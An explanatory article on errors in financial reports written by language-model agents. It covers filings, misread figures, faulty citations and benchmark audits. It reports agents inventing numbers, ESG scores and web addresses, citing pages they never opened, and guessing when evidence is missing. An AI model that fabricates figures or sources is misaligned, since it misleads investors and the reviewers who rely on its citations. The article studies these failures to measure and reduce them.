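# Factual accuracy and source attribution in financial reports written by language models

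## Company reports, filings and what counts as a source

An equity research report assesses a publicly traded company and advises investors to buy, hold or sell its shares. Analysts used to write all of these reports themselves, using company filings, market data and their own spreadsheets. Developers now also produce them with large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They set up the model as an *agent*, a program that carries out a task in several steps, in this case searching, reading, calculating and writing. The resulting reports look much like an analyst's work and contain many figures and citations, but some of the figures are wrong, some have no source, and some are correct numbers with the wrong meaning. To tell these problems apart, readers need to know something about what the reports contain and which documents they are based on.

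*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts of a professional equity research report: an overview of the company and its industry, a recommendation with a projected share value (typically for the next 12 months), the thesis that justifies the recommendation, an analysis of the accounts with forecasts, and the risks. Such a report runs from several pages to several tens of pages. Investment banks mostly reserve theirs for clients, and both institutions and private investors use equity research to decide where to invest. *FinRpt* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the report into six segments, including one for recent news and one for the company's management.

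An investment memo is shorter and often narrower. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had agents write memos of 900 to 1,200 words plus a table of six to eight metrics, each covering one company in one quarter. They forbade ratings and price targets, so the memos contained little except statements about what the company reported. The memos still averaged about 50 to 60 separate claims each. An earnings note is a similar document about a single announcement of results.

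### Filings, releases and data feeds

The main sources for a US company are the documents it must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. The SEC's investor education office describes the two central ones in *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*. Form 10-K, the annual report, covers the business, its risks, management's discussion of the results and the full financial statements, with an independent accountant's audit opinion. Form 10-Q is a shorter report that companies file after the first, second and third quarters. FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, notes in *Using Financial Statements to Evaluate Investment Opportunities* that the quarterly statements are unaudited. The chief executive and the finance chief must certify both forms, and the law prohibits materially false statements in them. The SEC does not vouch for their accuracy, so even the best source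 is the company's own account.

Companies don't file a 10-Q for the fourth quarter, so anyone who wants fourth-quarter revenue has to find it in the earnings release or subtract the first nine months from the full year. An agent that looks in the 10-K will find mostly full-year numbers. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), proposed in May of that year, would let companies replace the 10-Q with a half-yearly Form 10-S. If the SEC adopts it, some quarterly figures may have no quarterly filing to support them. It was still a proposal on November 24, when a group of Wharton professors criticised it in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

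An earnings release is a press release announcing a company's quarterly or annual results. Companies furnish it to the SEC with Form 8-K, the form for significant events. They must make most 8-K disclosures within four business days of the event, according to the SEC bulletin *How to Read an 8-K*. Companies send the proxy statement to shareholders before the annual meeting and typically file it with the SEC a month or two after the 10-K. The 10-K may refer readers to the proxy statement for information about directors and executive pay, in which case an agent that has only the 10-K won't find that information.

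Large investment managers file Form 13F each quarter to list their US share holdings. TickerPosts' *How to Read SEC Filings Without Getting Lost* explains that the list can appear up to 45 days after the quarter ends and covers only long positions (shares owned, as opposed to bets that prices will fall). A sentence about what a fund "holds" today may therefore rest on a list that is weeks or months old and leaves out any such bets.

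All of these filings are in EDGAR, the SEC's free public database. It holds the financial statements both as a readable document and as data in XBRL, a tagging standard that attaches a concept, an entity, a period and a unit to each reported number. For example, a revenue figure carries a tag for the concept "revenue", the company's identifier, the dates January 1 to December 31, 2025, and "US dollars". Companies choose concepts from a standard list and add their own when none fits. The tags are very useful but easy to overrate. Luo and colleagues point out that two figures with the same concept tag may still differ in period, unit or scope. A company's three-month revenue and its nine-month revenue, for example, are both tagged "revenue".

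Many agents take their numbers from commercial data feeds instead of EDGAR. These feeds compile company data into tidier formats for financial websites. Jin and colleagues use Yahoo Finance and the Chinese services Eastmoney and Sina Finance, among others. Feeds are quick to use and uniform, but the operator decides which line of each company's accounts to call "revenue", and the report's readers seldom learn how.

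Researchers rank these sources in different ways. Luo and colleagues put 10-Q and 10-K filings first, then earnings releases, then presentations and supplements, then transcripts of calls with investors, and they exclude everything else. They call this fixed set of official documents the *source bundle*. The agent writes from this bundle, and the checker verifies the agent's work against it. Haque and colleagues, whose agents browse the web, sort websites by trust. They rate the SEC's site, Reuters, CNBC and companies' investor pages as high-trust, and X, Investing.com, Macrotrends and Seeking Alpha as low-trust.

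### Two ways to misread a correct number

US companies must prepare their financial statements under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, or GAAP. They may also publish *non-GAAP* measures, which adjust a GAAP figure by leaving items out or adding them in. For example, a company might have net income of $80 million after a $30 million charge for closing a factory. Its earnings release may also show "adjusted net income" of $110 million, which leaves out the charge (and, for simplicity here, any tax effect). An agent that writes "net income was $110 million" has copied a number correctly from the release but overstated net income by more than a third.

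The Center for Audit Quality's *The Role of Auditors in Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Performance Indicators* explains that Regulation G requires a company reporting a non-GAAP measure to present the closest GAAP measure and reconcile the two. In an earnings release, the GAAP measure must have equal or greater prominence. The agent therefore has both figures but still has to pick the right one. It cannot rely on the name, because two companies may make different adjustments to reach their "adjusted" figures.

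Reporting periods also cause confusion. If a company has revenue of $300 million, $320 million and $340 million in its first three quarters, its third 10-Q will show both $340 million for the quarter and $960 million for the year to date. A report that gives third-quarter revenue as $960 million is wrong, even though that number appears in the filing, one column away from the correct one.

Luo and colleagues reproduce a memo on Home Depot in which the agent, OpenAI's Codex, almost certainly put annual figures in a paragraph about one quarter. The memo gave net sales of $39.7 billion for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024, but the same paragraph put building materials at $52.8 billion, decor at $51.8 billion and hardlines at $48.6 billion. Each of these product lines exceeds the company's total for the quarter, and together they add up to $153.2 billion, close to Home Depot's sales for the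 entire year. The automatic checker found one of the two numbers in each claim and marked the claims partially verified rather than refuted.

### How an agent writes a report

Most systems follow some version of the same sequence.

1. **Retrieve.** The agent breaks the request into smaller questions and searches for documents, or loads files that someone has supplied.
2. **Extract.** It picks out the figures and passages it needs.
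3. **Calculate.** It works out growth rates, margins and forecasts, either by running code or by producing the answer as text.
4. **Write.** It turns the material into sections.
5. **Cite.** It attaches a link or a document name to the statements.

A figure starts in a table cell, with a row label, a column heading and perhaps a note above the table that reads "in millions". Any of these can be lost at each step. In the last step, the model generates the citation the same way it generates the rest of the text, so there is no guarantee that the number came from the linked source.

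FinRobot, an early open-source platform from 2024, prompted language models to produce structured company analyses. Jin and colleagues criticise it for relying on fixed annual reports, which kept newer information out. Their FinRpt-Gen splits the work among nine agents. Four extract material from news, the income statement, the balance sheet and the cash flow statement. Another four write the analysis of finances, news, company developments and risks. The ninth forecasts the share's direction and recommends buying or selling.

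*Deep research agents* are more general. They search the web at length and write a long, cited report on almost any subject. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity all sell one. Haque and colleagues tested the 2025 versions, which ran on models that newer ones have since overtaken, and describe the process as a loop of planning, searching, reading, extracting, synthesizing and verifying. Anthropic's published reference agents for finance include an Earnings Reviewer, which uses the earnings call and filings to update a financial model and then drafts a note. Anthropic's documentation describes the output as "staged for human sign-off". Luo and colleagues found no systematic step in the Earnings Reviewer that checks each claim against the source, so that checking is left to the person who signs off.

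A closed bundle of sources keeps out bad websites, but it doesn't prevent all errors. The Home Depot memo contained errors even though the agent had the right documents and no others.

### Four questions about one figure

Suppose a report says "Norvane Tools had revenue of $4.2 billion in 2025" about an invented company and links to a source. A reader who asks whether the figure is accurate could be asking any of four things: whether it is true, whether the cited page contains it, whether a primary filing (the company's own official document) supports it, or whether the number refers to the same thing in its source as in the sentence. The last question is about the number's *binding*, which is the entity, concept, period, unit and scope it refers to.

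The answers can come apart while the sentence stays exactly the same:

| What lies behind the sentence | True? | In the cited page? | Supported by a filing? | Right meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10-K gives 2025 revenue of $4.2 billion, but the link leads to Norvane's home page | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The 10-K gives $2.4 billion; the cited news article has the digits the wrong way round | No | Yes | No | Yes |
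| The cited 10-K gives revenue of $5.1 billion, of which $4.2 billion came from the United States | No | Digits only | Digits only | No |
| The cited 10-K gives $4.2 billion; Norvane later finds that it booked some sales too early and restates the figure to $4.0 billion | No | Yes | Yes, until the restatement | Yes |

The US-sales row is hard to check automatically. A program that searches the filing for "4.2" will find it and pass the sentence unless it also compares the scope. Whether a study counts this as an error depends on how its checker works, so two studies can measure different things under the name "accuracy".

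Haque and colleagues chiefly ask the cited-page question. Their *factuality rate* for a report with N claims is

F = (100 / N) × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N),

where each v is 1 if the cited source supports the claim and 0 if it does not. They call a claim hallucinated when it is absent from the pages cited for it. On this measure the sentence with the home-page link fails although it is true, and the sentence with the misprint passes although it is false. That is a reasonable thing to measure, since a reader who clicks the link wants to find the number there. It just isn't truth.

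Luo and colleagues address the filing question and much of the question about meaning together. Before using a piece of evidence, their checker tests whether it matches the claim in company, period, metric definition, accounting basis, scope, units and document version. They say that their labels show whether a claim agrees with the selected disclosures, "not whether it is true in some absolute sense." The revenue figure that was later restated would pass if the bundle held only the original 10-K.

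Calculated figures are harder to trace to a source. If the sentence continued "up 8% from 2024", the 8% might be correct without appearing in any document. A checker then has to find revenue for both years and recalculate the change, as Luo and colleagues' pipeline does. A checker that searches only for the text "8%" will fail to confirm a correct claim.

### Supported, refuted and unverified

Three labels cover most of what a checker can conclude. A claim is *supported* when evidence about the same company, period and measure backs its content, and *refuted* when such evidence directly contradicts it. A factual claim that could be checked is *unverified* when the available evidence neither supports nor refutes it. Luo and colleagues call the first label "verified" and add two more. "Partially verified" is for claims whose central statement holds while some detail stays open, and "not applicable"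 is for opinions and disclaimers, such as "the outlook is constructive".

Claims are harder to refute because the evidence must match them. If a memo gives Norvane's fourth-quarter revenue as $1.1 billion and the only available figure is $4.2 billion for the year, the annual figure doesn't refute the claim, because it covers a different period. By contrast, the Home Depot memo stated that growth in comparable sales was "not disclosed", and the earnings release in the bundle refuted this by giving an increase of 0.8%.

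A study's headline figure can change greatly depending on how it treats unverified claims. Suppose a report makes 50 claims, and the evidence supports 40, contradicts one and is inconclusive on the other nine. Haque and colleagues' formula gives zero to any claim that isn't supported, so it would rate the report 80% factual. Luo and colleagues do not count unverified claims as errors, so their main measure would give the same report a refuted rate of 2%.

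## How unsourced figures and placeholder citations arise: cases and agent logs

Checkers often mark a claim unverified because its citation is faulty, whether or not the figure is correct. Some faulty citations are obvious on the page, others only when someone opens the link, and a few only when the reader reads the source carefully.

### Faults a reader can see on the page

The simplest fault is a figure with no citation, and human analysts often make it. When Haque and colleagues checked professional reports alongside the generated ones, many of the professional ones lacked citations, so they had a language model search the web for evidence on each claim. One analyst's table gave CVS's operating income for fiscal 2023 as $14,599 million, whereas the company's release gives $13,743 million. The researchers warn that some claims the model classed as errors may be correct. The analyst may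 have made a mistake or used a different definition of operating income, and a reader can't tell which because the table cites no source.

An agent may also leave figures uncited because its developers told it to. *Mind2Report* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent that writes commercial reports such as market assessments and competitor analyses. The agent's instructions require a reference number for every argument, but when several consecutive sentences draw on one source, only the last should carry the number. Many human writers do the same, but readers still have to guess whether the reference at the end of a paragraph covers a figure in the middle.

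Mind2Report's design also suggests how a *placeholder citation* could arise. A placeholder, such as the word "source" in brackets, takes the place of a citation but doesn't identify a document that a reader could check. In this system, the model writes placeholders on purpose, and a later step matches each one to a list of sources the agent has collected. If that step failed, the finished report would contain a leftover placeholder or a figure with no citation. This could plausibly happen, but there is little evidence that leftover placeholders reach readers of company reports. The well-documented cases involve citations that look complete, such as the invented references that consultancies have had to remove from published reports.

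Real references are also of little use when readers cannot tell which claims they support. Cheng and colleagues asked models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write commercial reports without a research agent built around them. The models often listed their sources together at the end, without linking them to specific claims. The researchers could not match sources to statements, so they dropped the citation measures from that comparison. As a result, the models with the least checkable references received no hallucination score.

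### Faults behind the link

Haque and colleagues class a claim as non-verifiable, rather than hallucinated, when its link is generic, dynamic or inaccessible. A generic link leads to a page such as a company's investor relations home page, which may hold hundreds of documents. A dynamic link leads to a page whose content changes, such as a live share quote, so the price the agent cited may no longer be there when a reader checks. One agent gave a better link when it supported a figure of $26.34 billion for Apple's quarterly services sales with the specific filing on the SEC's site, where the number will not change.

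Language models sometimes cite web pages that never existed. One generated report valued Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys (both make engineering software) at approximately $35 billion and cited a press release on PR Newswire. Other sources support the figure, but the link returns a "not found" error. The researchers looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and concluded that the page had never existed. This is a strong inference but not quite proof, because the archive doesn't hold every page. The address also looks like a guess, since it consists of the site's name, the two company names and the word "acquisition".

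A cited page may be real but lack the figure. Another report gave Amazon's share count as approximately 10.6 billion and cited an article by Futurum Group, a research firm, on Amazon's results for the first quarter of 2025. Other evidence supports the number, but the article doesn't mention the share count. The error is easy to miss because the article covers the right company and a suitable quarter.

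In a third case, the source contradicts the claim. An agent wrote in a report on Amazon that the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, closed its investigation of the company's marketplace in February 2024. The agent cited the regulator's own page on the case, which is the best source for that date, but the timetable there gives 3 November as the closing date.

The figure cited to the invented press release was true, and the date cited to the official government page was false. Haque and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common each fault is. But the cases show that it is hard to judge a figure by how its link looks.

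### Numbers that disagree within one report

Following every link won't catch a report that contradicts itself. In one report on a bank, an agent valued the shares on the assumption that revenue would grow 8% a year from 2022 to 2029. Its own table, in a different section, had revenue rising from $128.7 billion to $250.0 billion over those seven years. Haque and colleagues worked out the rate that the table implies:

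(250.0 / 128.7)^(1/7) − 1 ≈ 9.9% a year

Growth of 8% would have produced about $221 billion in 2029, so the two sections differ by roughly $29 billion. In another report, the valuation assumed operating margins of 32–34%, while the forecast table showed 35.1% for 2028 and 35.3% for 2029. Neither forecast has a source that could show which figure is right, and a checker that examines claims one at a time would miss both contradictions. The researchers found almost no such contradictions in the professional reports.

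Cheng and colleagues measured the same fault across 200 commercial topics. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find pairs of statements in a report about the same thing, and the consistency score is the share of those pairs that do not contradict each other. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 64.13 out of 100, so Gemini found a contradiction in more than a third of the pairs. The score depends on one model's judgments, and it may not carry over to reports on single companies because the topics were markets and industries.

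### Agent logs and where the errors began

Researchers need the agent's log, or *trajectory*, to find the step that produced a wrong figure, because the finished report doesn't show it. The log records each search, table query and calculation.

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, used 357 trajectories published by Snorkel, a company that prepares data for AI developers. In these trajectories, five models answered multi-step financial questions using tools that query tables from companies' 10-K filings. Snorkel marked 190 of the answers as wrong and stated a reason for each. The researchers gave each wrong trajectory and its reason to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and had it choose one category for the earliest cause of the error.

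| Category | What it covers | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity | Evidence that is missing, wrong or doesn't support the value | 145 | 76.3% |
| Financial-model fidelity | Wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Comparability | Mismatched companies, units, measures or bases | 8 | 4.2% |
| Temporal integrity | Wrong, outdated, future or unavailable period | 3 | 1.6% |
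| Accounting integrity | Errors of arithmetic or sign, or figures that break an accounting rule | 2 | 1.1% |

An error about Walmart is an example of the largest category. Asked how the company's domestic and international operations had performed, an agent queried the table for total income before tax when it needed the one for income from continuing operations. It then reported that income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%. Rerunning the agent's calculation would have produced the same wrong figure, and a link to Walmart's filing would have worked. Only someone who knew which table to use would have noticed the error.

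The Caterpillar error is different because the agent had the data it needed. When asked how significant the company's Resource Industries segment was, it divided the segment's revenue by total company revenue and got 19.1%. According to Guan and colleagues, it should have divided by the combined revenue of the reportable segments (the divisions whose results a company must disclose separately), which gives 17.5%. According to the log, the agent had retrieved both totals. The two percentages imply that the segments' combined revenue was about 9% larger than the company's, which can happen because divisions sell to one another and the company-wide total excludes those sales.

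An analyst could defend either denominator, at least if the question didn't specify one. The sentence "Resource Industries accounts for 19.1% of Caterpillar's revenue" is true. The agent's mistake, if it was one, was in choosing between two reasonable measures, which is much harder to check than a digit.

In two smaller cases, agents misdescribed their own results. One agent working on Citibank's pension expense correctly calculated −27 + 21 = −6 but reported a $6 million increase. Another, working on Apple's leases, found that 43.3% of the obligations fell due after more than five years and called this the majority.

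Another of the paper's examples may be mislabeled. An agent compared a concentration ratio for Walmart in fiscal 2025 with the same ratio for Tesla in fiscal 2024, and the researchers present this as an error of period. But Walmart's fiscal 2025 ended on January 31, 2025, and Tesla's fiscal year is the calendar year, so the two periods share eleven months. Unless the question specified the year, this was the sensible comparison, and the answer must have been wrong for some other reason.

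One call to one model assigned each label, and no human validated the labels, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. This probably matters little for the main finding. If a reviewer moved a quarter of the source-fidelity errors to other categories, source fidelity would still account for 109 of the 190 errors, or 57%. But a handful of changed labels could double the count of period or arithmetic errors, so the difference between 1.6% and 1.1% is too small to rely on.

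The counting rule also favours the largest category, source errors, because retrieval comes early in a trajectory. If an agent fetched the wrong table and then misapplied a formula to it, the case counts only as a source error. These agents queried tables instead of browsing the web, so "source fidelity" here mostly doesn't concern dead links. The researchers' point about arithmetic does seem safe. Only two errors began with arithmetic, so a tool that only reruns an agent's calculations would catch very few errors.

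### Thirteen error types in Fin-RATE

"Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence" lumps together an agent that never found the right page and one that found it and then made something up. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, separate the two. They tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about the SEC filings of 43 companies. A third of the questions concern a single passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. Human experts answered 92%, 83% and 86% of them correctly, so most of the questions are fair ones. From the wrong answers they read while building the test, the researchers drew up a list of error types:

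| Group | Error types |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Needed passage never found; found but ranked too low; found but swamped by misleading passages |
| Generation | Hallucination; self-contradiction; excessive inference; failure to combine pieces of evidence |
| Finance | Imprecise number; wrong unit or scale; wrong period; wrong formula or arithmetic |
| Understanding | Misread question; failure to pick out what matters in a long text |

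Jiang and colleagues use *hallucination* for content that contradicts the evidence or has no basis in it, whereas Haque and colleagues use it for a claim missing from its cited pages. Jiang and colleagues distinguish invented numbers, invented facts about a company, unsupported comparisons and invented trends.

One model failed to extract a company's current assets and current liabilities from the balance sheet and made up values instead. It used them to calculate the current ratio, which is current assets divided by current liabilities and roughly indicates whether a company can pay its bills over the next year. The invented ratios moved in the opposite direction from the real ones, so the model got the company's trend backwards. Another model mixed 2021 data into an answer about 2020 and credited Cadiz with an improvement in cash that belonged to a different company, Houston, when Cadiz's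 cash had deteriorated. A third model recalled two percentages correctly, 70% and 65%, but swapped their years.

The types of error varied with the type of question. When the models had to compare companies, the most common error was inventing a fact about one of them, with 22,885 cases among 42,500 answers. On questions about several years, the largest share of errors (35.4%) came from misreading the question, typically by summarising each year instead of describing what had changed. These questions also produced more invented trends (8.4% of errors) and wrong periods (5.0%) than the other types did.

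These shares don't match those of Guan and colleagues. Three language models graded the answers in Fin-RATE, and an error type counted if any grader flagged it, so a single answer can appear under several headings. In this part of the test, the models being tested were also given the right passages, to rule out retrieval errors. If anything, this makes the results more worrying, because many of the inventions came from models that already had the evidence.

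### Why agents fill the gaps

Failed retrieval is the proposed cause with the best evidence. Jiang and colleagues ran a second test in which a search program chose five passages for the model to read. GPT-5's accuracy on single-passage questions fell from 43.0% with the right passages to 26.2% with the best search method. On comparisons between companies it fell from 43.6% to 10.8%, and on questions about several years from 43.5% to 18.8%.

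The two runs are not perfectly comparable, because the second used samples of 500 questions of each type and GPT-5 could also search the web in the first. Still, Qwen3-235B, an open model without web search, fell from 39.9% to 23.8% on single-passage questions. The researchers conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, which seems right given these numbers. These models got only one set of passages, so an agent that can search again after a failed first attempt may see a smaller drop.

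Failed retrieval explains why a model lacks a number, but not why it supplies one anyway. On the company comparisons, with the search method that suited it best, GPT-5 answered 54 of 500 questions correctly, 198 partly and 247 wrongly, and graders classed the remaining answer as empty, irrelevant or off-topic. DeepSeek-V3, with the same search method, had 248 answers in that class. The comparison is rough because an off-topic answer isn't the same as saying that the documents don't give the figure, but models clearly differ in how readily they answer without the evidence.

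A common explanation is that training rewards guessing. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away c points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for declining to answer. A model whose guess has probability p of being right can expect p − c(1 − p) points from guessing, so a guess pays whenever

p > c / (1 + c).

With no penalty for wrong answers, c is 0 and any guess that might be right is worth making. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, only if it is more than 75% sure. Fin-RATE's own scale favours guessing because a wrong answer scores higher than no answer. To combine the three graders' verdicts, Jiang and colleagues give 5 points for a correct answer, 3 for a partly correct one, 1 for a wrong one and 0 for an empty or off-topic one.

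There is only weak evidence that finance-specific training makes models guess more. Jiang and colleagues argue that it reinforces "template-based guessing", in which a model fills in missing numbers from familiar patterns, but they compared finished models and ran no training experiment. Fino1-14B, a finance model, and Qwen3-14B, a general model of the same size, got almost the same number of company comparisons right (41 and 42 out of 2,500). The finance model gave 904 wrong answers and 794 empty or off-topic ones, against 657 and 1,361 for the general model, which fits the idea that it guesses more. But the gap in empty or off-topic answers was much smaller between TouchstoneGPT-7B, another finance model, and the general Qwen3-8B (1,251 and 1,346).

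Templates may add to the pressure by requiring figures that the agent can't find. Haque and colleagues based their prompts on the structure of professional reports, and the agents' reports contained nearly 100% of the sections requested. A sample report on Apple includes a section on ESG (environmental, social and governance) risk with a score of 18.7. Specialist rating firms produce such scores, so an agent can't work one out from a 10-K. It has to find the published score, leave a gap or invent a score. ESG ratings accounted for 31% of the hallucinated numbers in OpenAI's reports and 19% of those in Gemini's.

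The link between those two facts is an inference that Haque and colleagues don't draw. OpenAI's percentages are all consistent with a total of 32 errors, so the 31% is probably about ten figures. ESG ratings made up only 5% of the hallucinated numbers for Perplexity and under 1% for Grok, so a template can't be the full explanation. Some scores may also have been right but unreadable to the checker on the rating firms' pages.

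A model that writes a web address word by word can produce one that looks right but doesn't lead to a page. The Synopsys link fits this explanation, but it is a single case, and the language model that extracted the links from the reports could have miscopied it. In Mind2Report, the model writes only a citation mark, which software then matches to a stored source. This should prevent invented addresses, although the model can still pick the wrong source.

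An agent can also cite a real page that it never opened. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet in 36 runs. The agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had a tool for opening pages but never used it in 18 runs. It wrote from search results alone and cited 35 sources per report on average. Its citation records included excerpts from those sources, so the references were not invented. The agent built on an OpenAI model opened official documents and cited about seven sources per report, but its citation records contained only an address, with no passage to check. Sharma and Suchdev did not test whether the claims were correct, so the study does not show which approach leads to more errors.

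Haque and colleagues offer a reasonable guess that sections of a report contradict each other because agents research the sections in parallel and nothing forces the sections to agree. The Mind2Report agent instead writes its sections in order, with the earlier text in view. When Cheng and colleagues made it write the whole report at once, its consistency score fell from 75.8 to 55.2. Dividing a report into sections therefore doesn't in itself reduce consistency, at least when each section builds on the last, but the experiment didn't test writing them in parallel. Removing the step that condenses web pages into short statements of evidence lowered the score almost as much, to 58.3, even though the agent still wrote its sections in order. Some contradictions may therefore come from the material the agent works from rather than from how it writes the sections.

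## Audits that open the cited pages

To estimate how common bad citations are, rather than just find a few, someone has to open the page behind each citation and compare it with the sentence that cites it. Haque and colleagues at JPMorganChase did this for equity research, and a team at the accounting and consulting firm PwC did it for reports on general topics.

### Four agents and two research firms

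Haque and colleagues picked 25 S&P 500 companies at random from the information technology, financials and health care sectors. Through a paid Yahoo Finance subscription, they obtained 100 reports on these companies from two research firms, which they call Firm A and Firm B. Analysts had published the reports before the companies released results for the first and second quarters of fiscal 2025.

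The researchers then had deep research agents from OpenAI, Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Perplexity write matching reports. OpenAI's o3 model first outlined what each firm's reports contain, and the researchers put these outlines in the prompts so that each agent wrote in both a Firm A style and a Firm B style. Because the agents wrote later than the analysts, sometimes when the results were already public, the researchers instructed them to use only material available when the analysts published. Nearly all of the agents' citations complied.

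OpenAI's GPT-5 extracted each report's claims and their links. A program then pulled the text from each linked page, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the text supported the claim. If the program couldn't read the page, GPT-4o searched the web for the cited source and compared the claim with it. Each claim counted towards one of three rates: factuality if the cited source supported it, hallucination if the source didn't contain it, and non-verification if the claim couldn't be checked from the link.

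| Agent | Report style | Factuality | Hallucination | Non-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Firm A | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | Firm A | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini | Firm A | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | Firm A | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |
| OpenAI | Firm B | 83.0% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity | Firm B | 81.0% | 17.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini | Firm B | 45.0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
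| Grok | Firm B | 40.6% | 45.7% | 13.7% |

The hallucination rate includes true claims with the wrong source as well as false claims. When Luo and colleagues checked memos against company filings and counted only claims that the evidence contradicted, they got rates of 1.17% to 1.77%. The two studies differ in many other ways, but much of the gap between their rates probably comes from what they count. The distinction between the second and third rates is also unclear. By definition, a claim with an inaccessible link is non-verifiable, yet the researchers describe a claim with an invented link as a hallucination.

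Gemini's factuality fell by almost 25 points from the Firm A style to the Firm B style, but its hallucination rate fell too. The whole drop in factuality came from links that didn't let the checker judge the claim. If we exclude those claims and divide factuality by the sum of factuality and hallucination, Gemini scores about 80% in the Firm A style and 79% in the Firm B style. OpenAI stays at about 88%, but Grok falls from 61% to 47%, which looks like a real decline. This measure favors Gemini, because the excluded claims may well be less accurate than the rest, and readers can't check them either.

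A separate audit, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), also found a higher share of dead links from Gemini's agent than from OpenAI's. It covered 11,309 links from the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent and 4,121 from OpenAI's, all from general research reports. Among Gemini's links, 18.5% didn't work, and 13.3% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, so those pages probably never existed. The figures for OpenAI were 10.1% and 3.5%, so most of its dead links had once led to real pages. Gemini's agent also cited more links per question, 113 against 41.

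Cited sources supported numeric claims less often than descriptive ones, such as statements about lawsuits or policies. This was true for every agent in both styles, except for Perplexity in the Firm B style. In the Firm A style, the cited source supported 73.7% of Perplexity's numeric claims and 88.7% of its descriptive ones.

The rates probably leave out many uncited figures. GPT-5 was extracting claims together with their citations and averaged only 19 to 30 per report, whereas Luo and colleagues found 50 to 60 claims in memos of about a thousand words. An agent that left its doubtful numbers uncited might therefore score better.

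### Quality scores and trusted sites

Haque and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on comprehensiveness, coherence, quality of assumptions and depth of analysis. Separately, they counted how many of the cited websites were on their high-trust list.

| Author | High-trust sites (A / B) | Overall quality (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 88.2% / 83.1% | 2.02 / 1.57 |
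| Perplexity | 74.6% / 77.2% | 2.12 / 1.68 |
| Gemini | 61.0% / 59.4% | 2.31 / 1.78 |
| Grok | 54.8% / 65.3% | 2.02 / 1.55 |
| Professional analysts | not rated | 2.84 / 1.96 |

Gemini's reports scored highest for quality among the four agents in both styles, but third for factuality. This can happen because GPT-5 graded quality from the report's text alone and was told not to use outside facts. It never opened a link, so a report could lose marks for missing citations but not for false ones. A high quality score is therefore very weak evidence that the numbers have sources.

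The analysts' lead over the agents was large for Firm A and small for Firm B. Firm A's reports scored 3.73 for depth, against 3.00 for Gemini's. Neither explained its assumptions well, with Gemini scoring 2.00 and Firm A 1.91. Firm A's scores may come from a small number of reports, because an average of 11 whole-number grades can come out at 2.73, 1.91 or 3.73, but an average of 25 or 50 can't.

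To choose a judge, the researchers had eight experts grade 32 agent reports on eight companies, with at least two experts per report. They then counted how often each model's grading of a pair of reports matched the experts'. GPT-5 matched in 80.0% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 31.2%. The correlation between GPT-5's grades and the experts' was 0.67, which is decent for a task this subjective, though the sample was small. GPT-5's grades don't seem biased towards its maker, OpenAI, since they put OpenAI's agent near the bottom. The test covered only the quality grades, not GPT-4.1's verdicts on individual claims.

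In the Firm A style, the ranking by trusted sites matches the ranking by factuality. In the Firm B style, Grok cited more trusted sites than Gemini but had lower factuality. Grok's agent can search posts on X, which is on the low-trust list, and this may explain part of its score. The study doesn't combine the two measures, so we don't know how many claims a trusted page supported. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet audits the claim, the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source together.

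The agents' forecasts were mostly worse than Firm A's too. Firm A's revenue forecasts were off by 10.6% on average, and the agents' by 18.7% to 24.7%. Three of the four agents forecast revenue more accurately than Firm B, but all four were less accurate on earnings per share.

### How the professional reports fared

Because the professional reports often had no citations to open, Haque and colleagues had GPT-5.2 extract their claims and search the web for evidence. For Firm A, the model verified 75.93% of the claims, could not verify 19.35% and labelled 4.72% as errors.

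Some of those errors are doubtful. In one case, an analyst wrote that Johnson & Johnson had bought Momenta Pharmaceuticals for $6 billion, and the model found a release giving an equity value of $6.5 billion. The difference exceeded the 1% tolerance, so it counted as an error. The analyst may have rounded the price or subtracted the cash that came with the company. The researchers examined the labelled errors and found that they usually came from rounding or conflicting evidence.

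The 86.0% for OpenAI's agent, against Firm A's 75.93%, doesn't show that the agent is more accurate than the analysts, because their claims were checked differently. The page the agent cited had to support its claim, whereas any page on the web could confirm an analyst's claim. On the other hand, the agent gave its checker a link to start from, and the analysts didn't. Analysts may also use interviews, paid databases and their own estimates, which a web search won't find. The 4.72% error rate isn't comparable with the agents' hallucination rates either, because it can't include true claims with bad links. A fair comparison would remove the citations from the agents' reports and check both sets with the same web search, but the researchers didn't do this.

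The paper reports Firm B's figures as 51.08% verified, 2.32% not verifiable and 2.32% errors, which add up to 55.72% instead of 100%. One of the two 2.32% figures is probably a copying error. If the verified and error figures are right, the non-verifiable share should be 46.60%, but that is a guess, and Firm B's figures are best left out of any comparison.

### Newer models on finance questions

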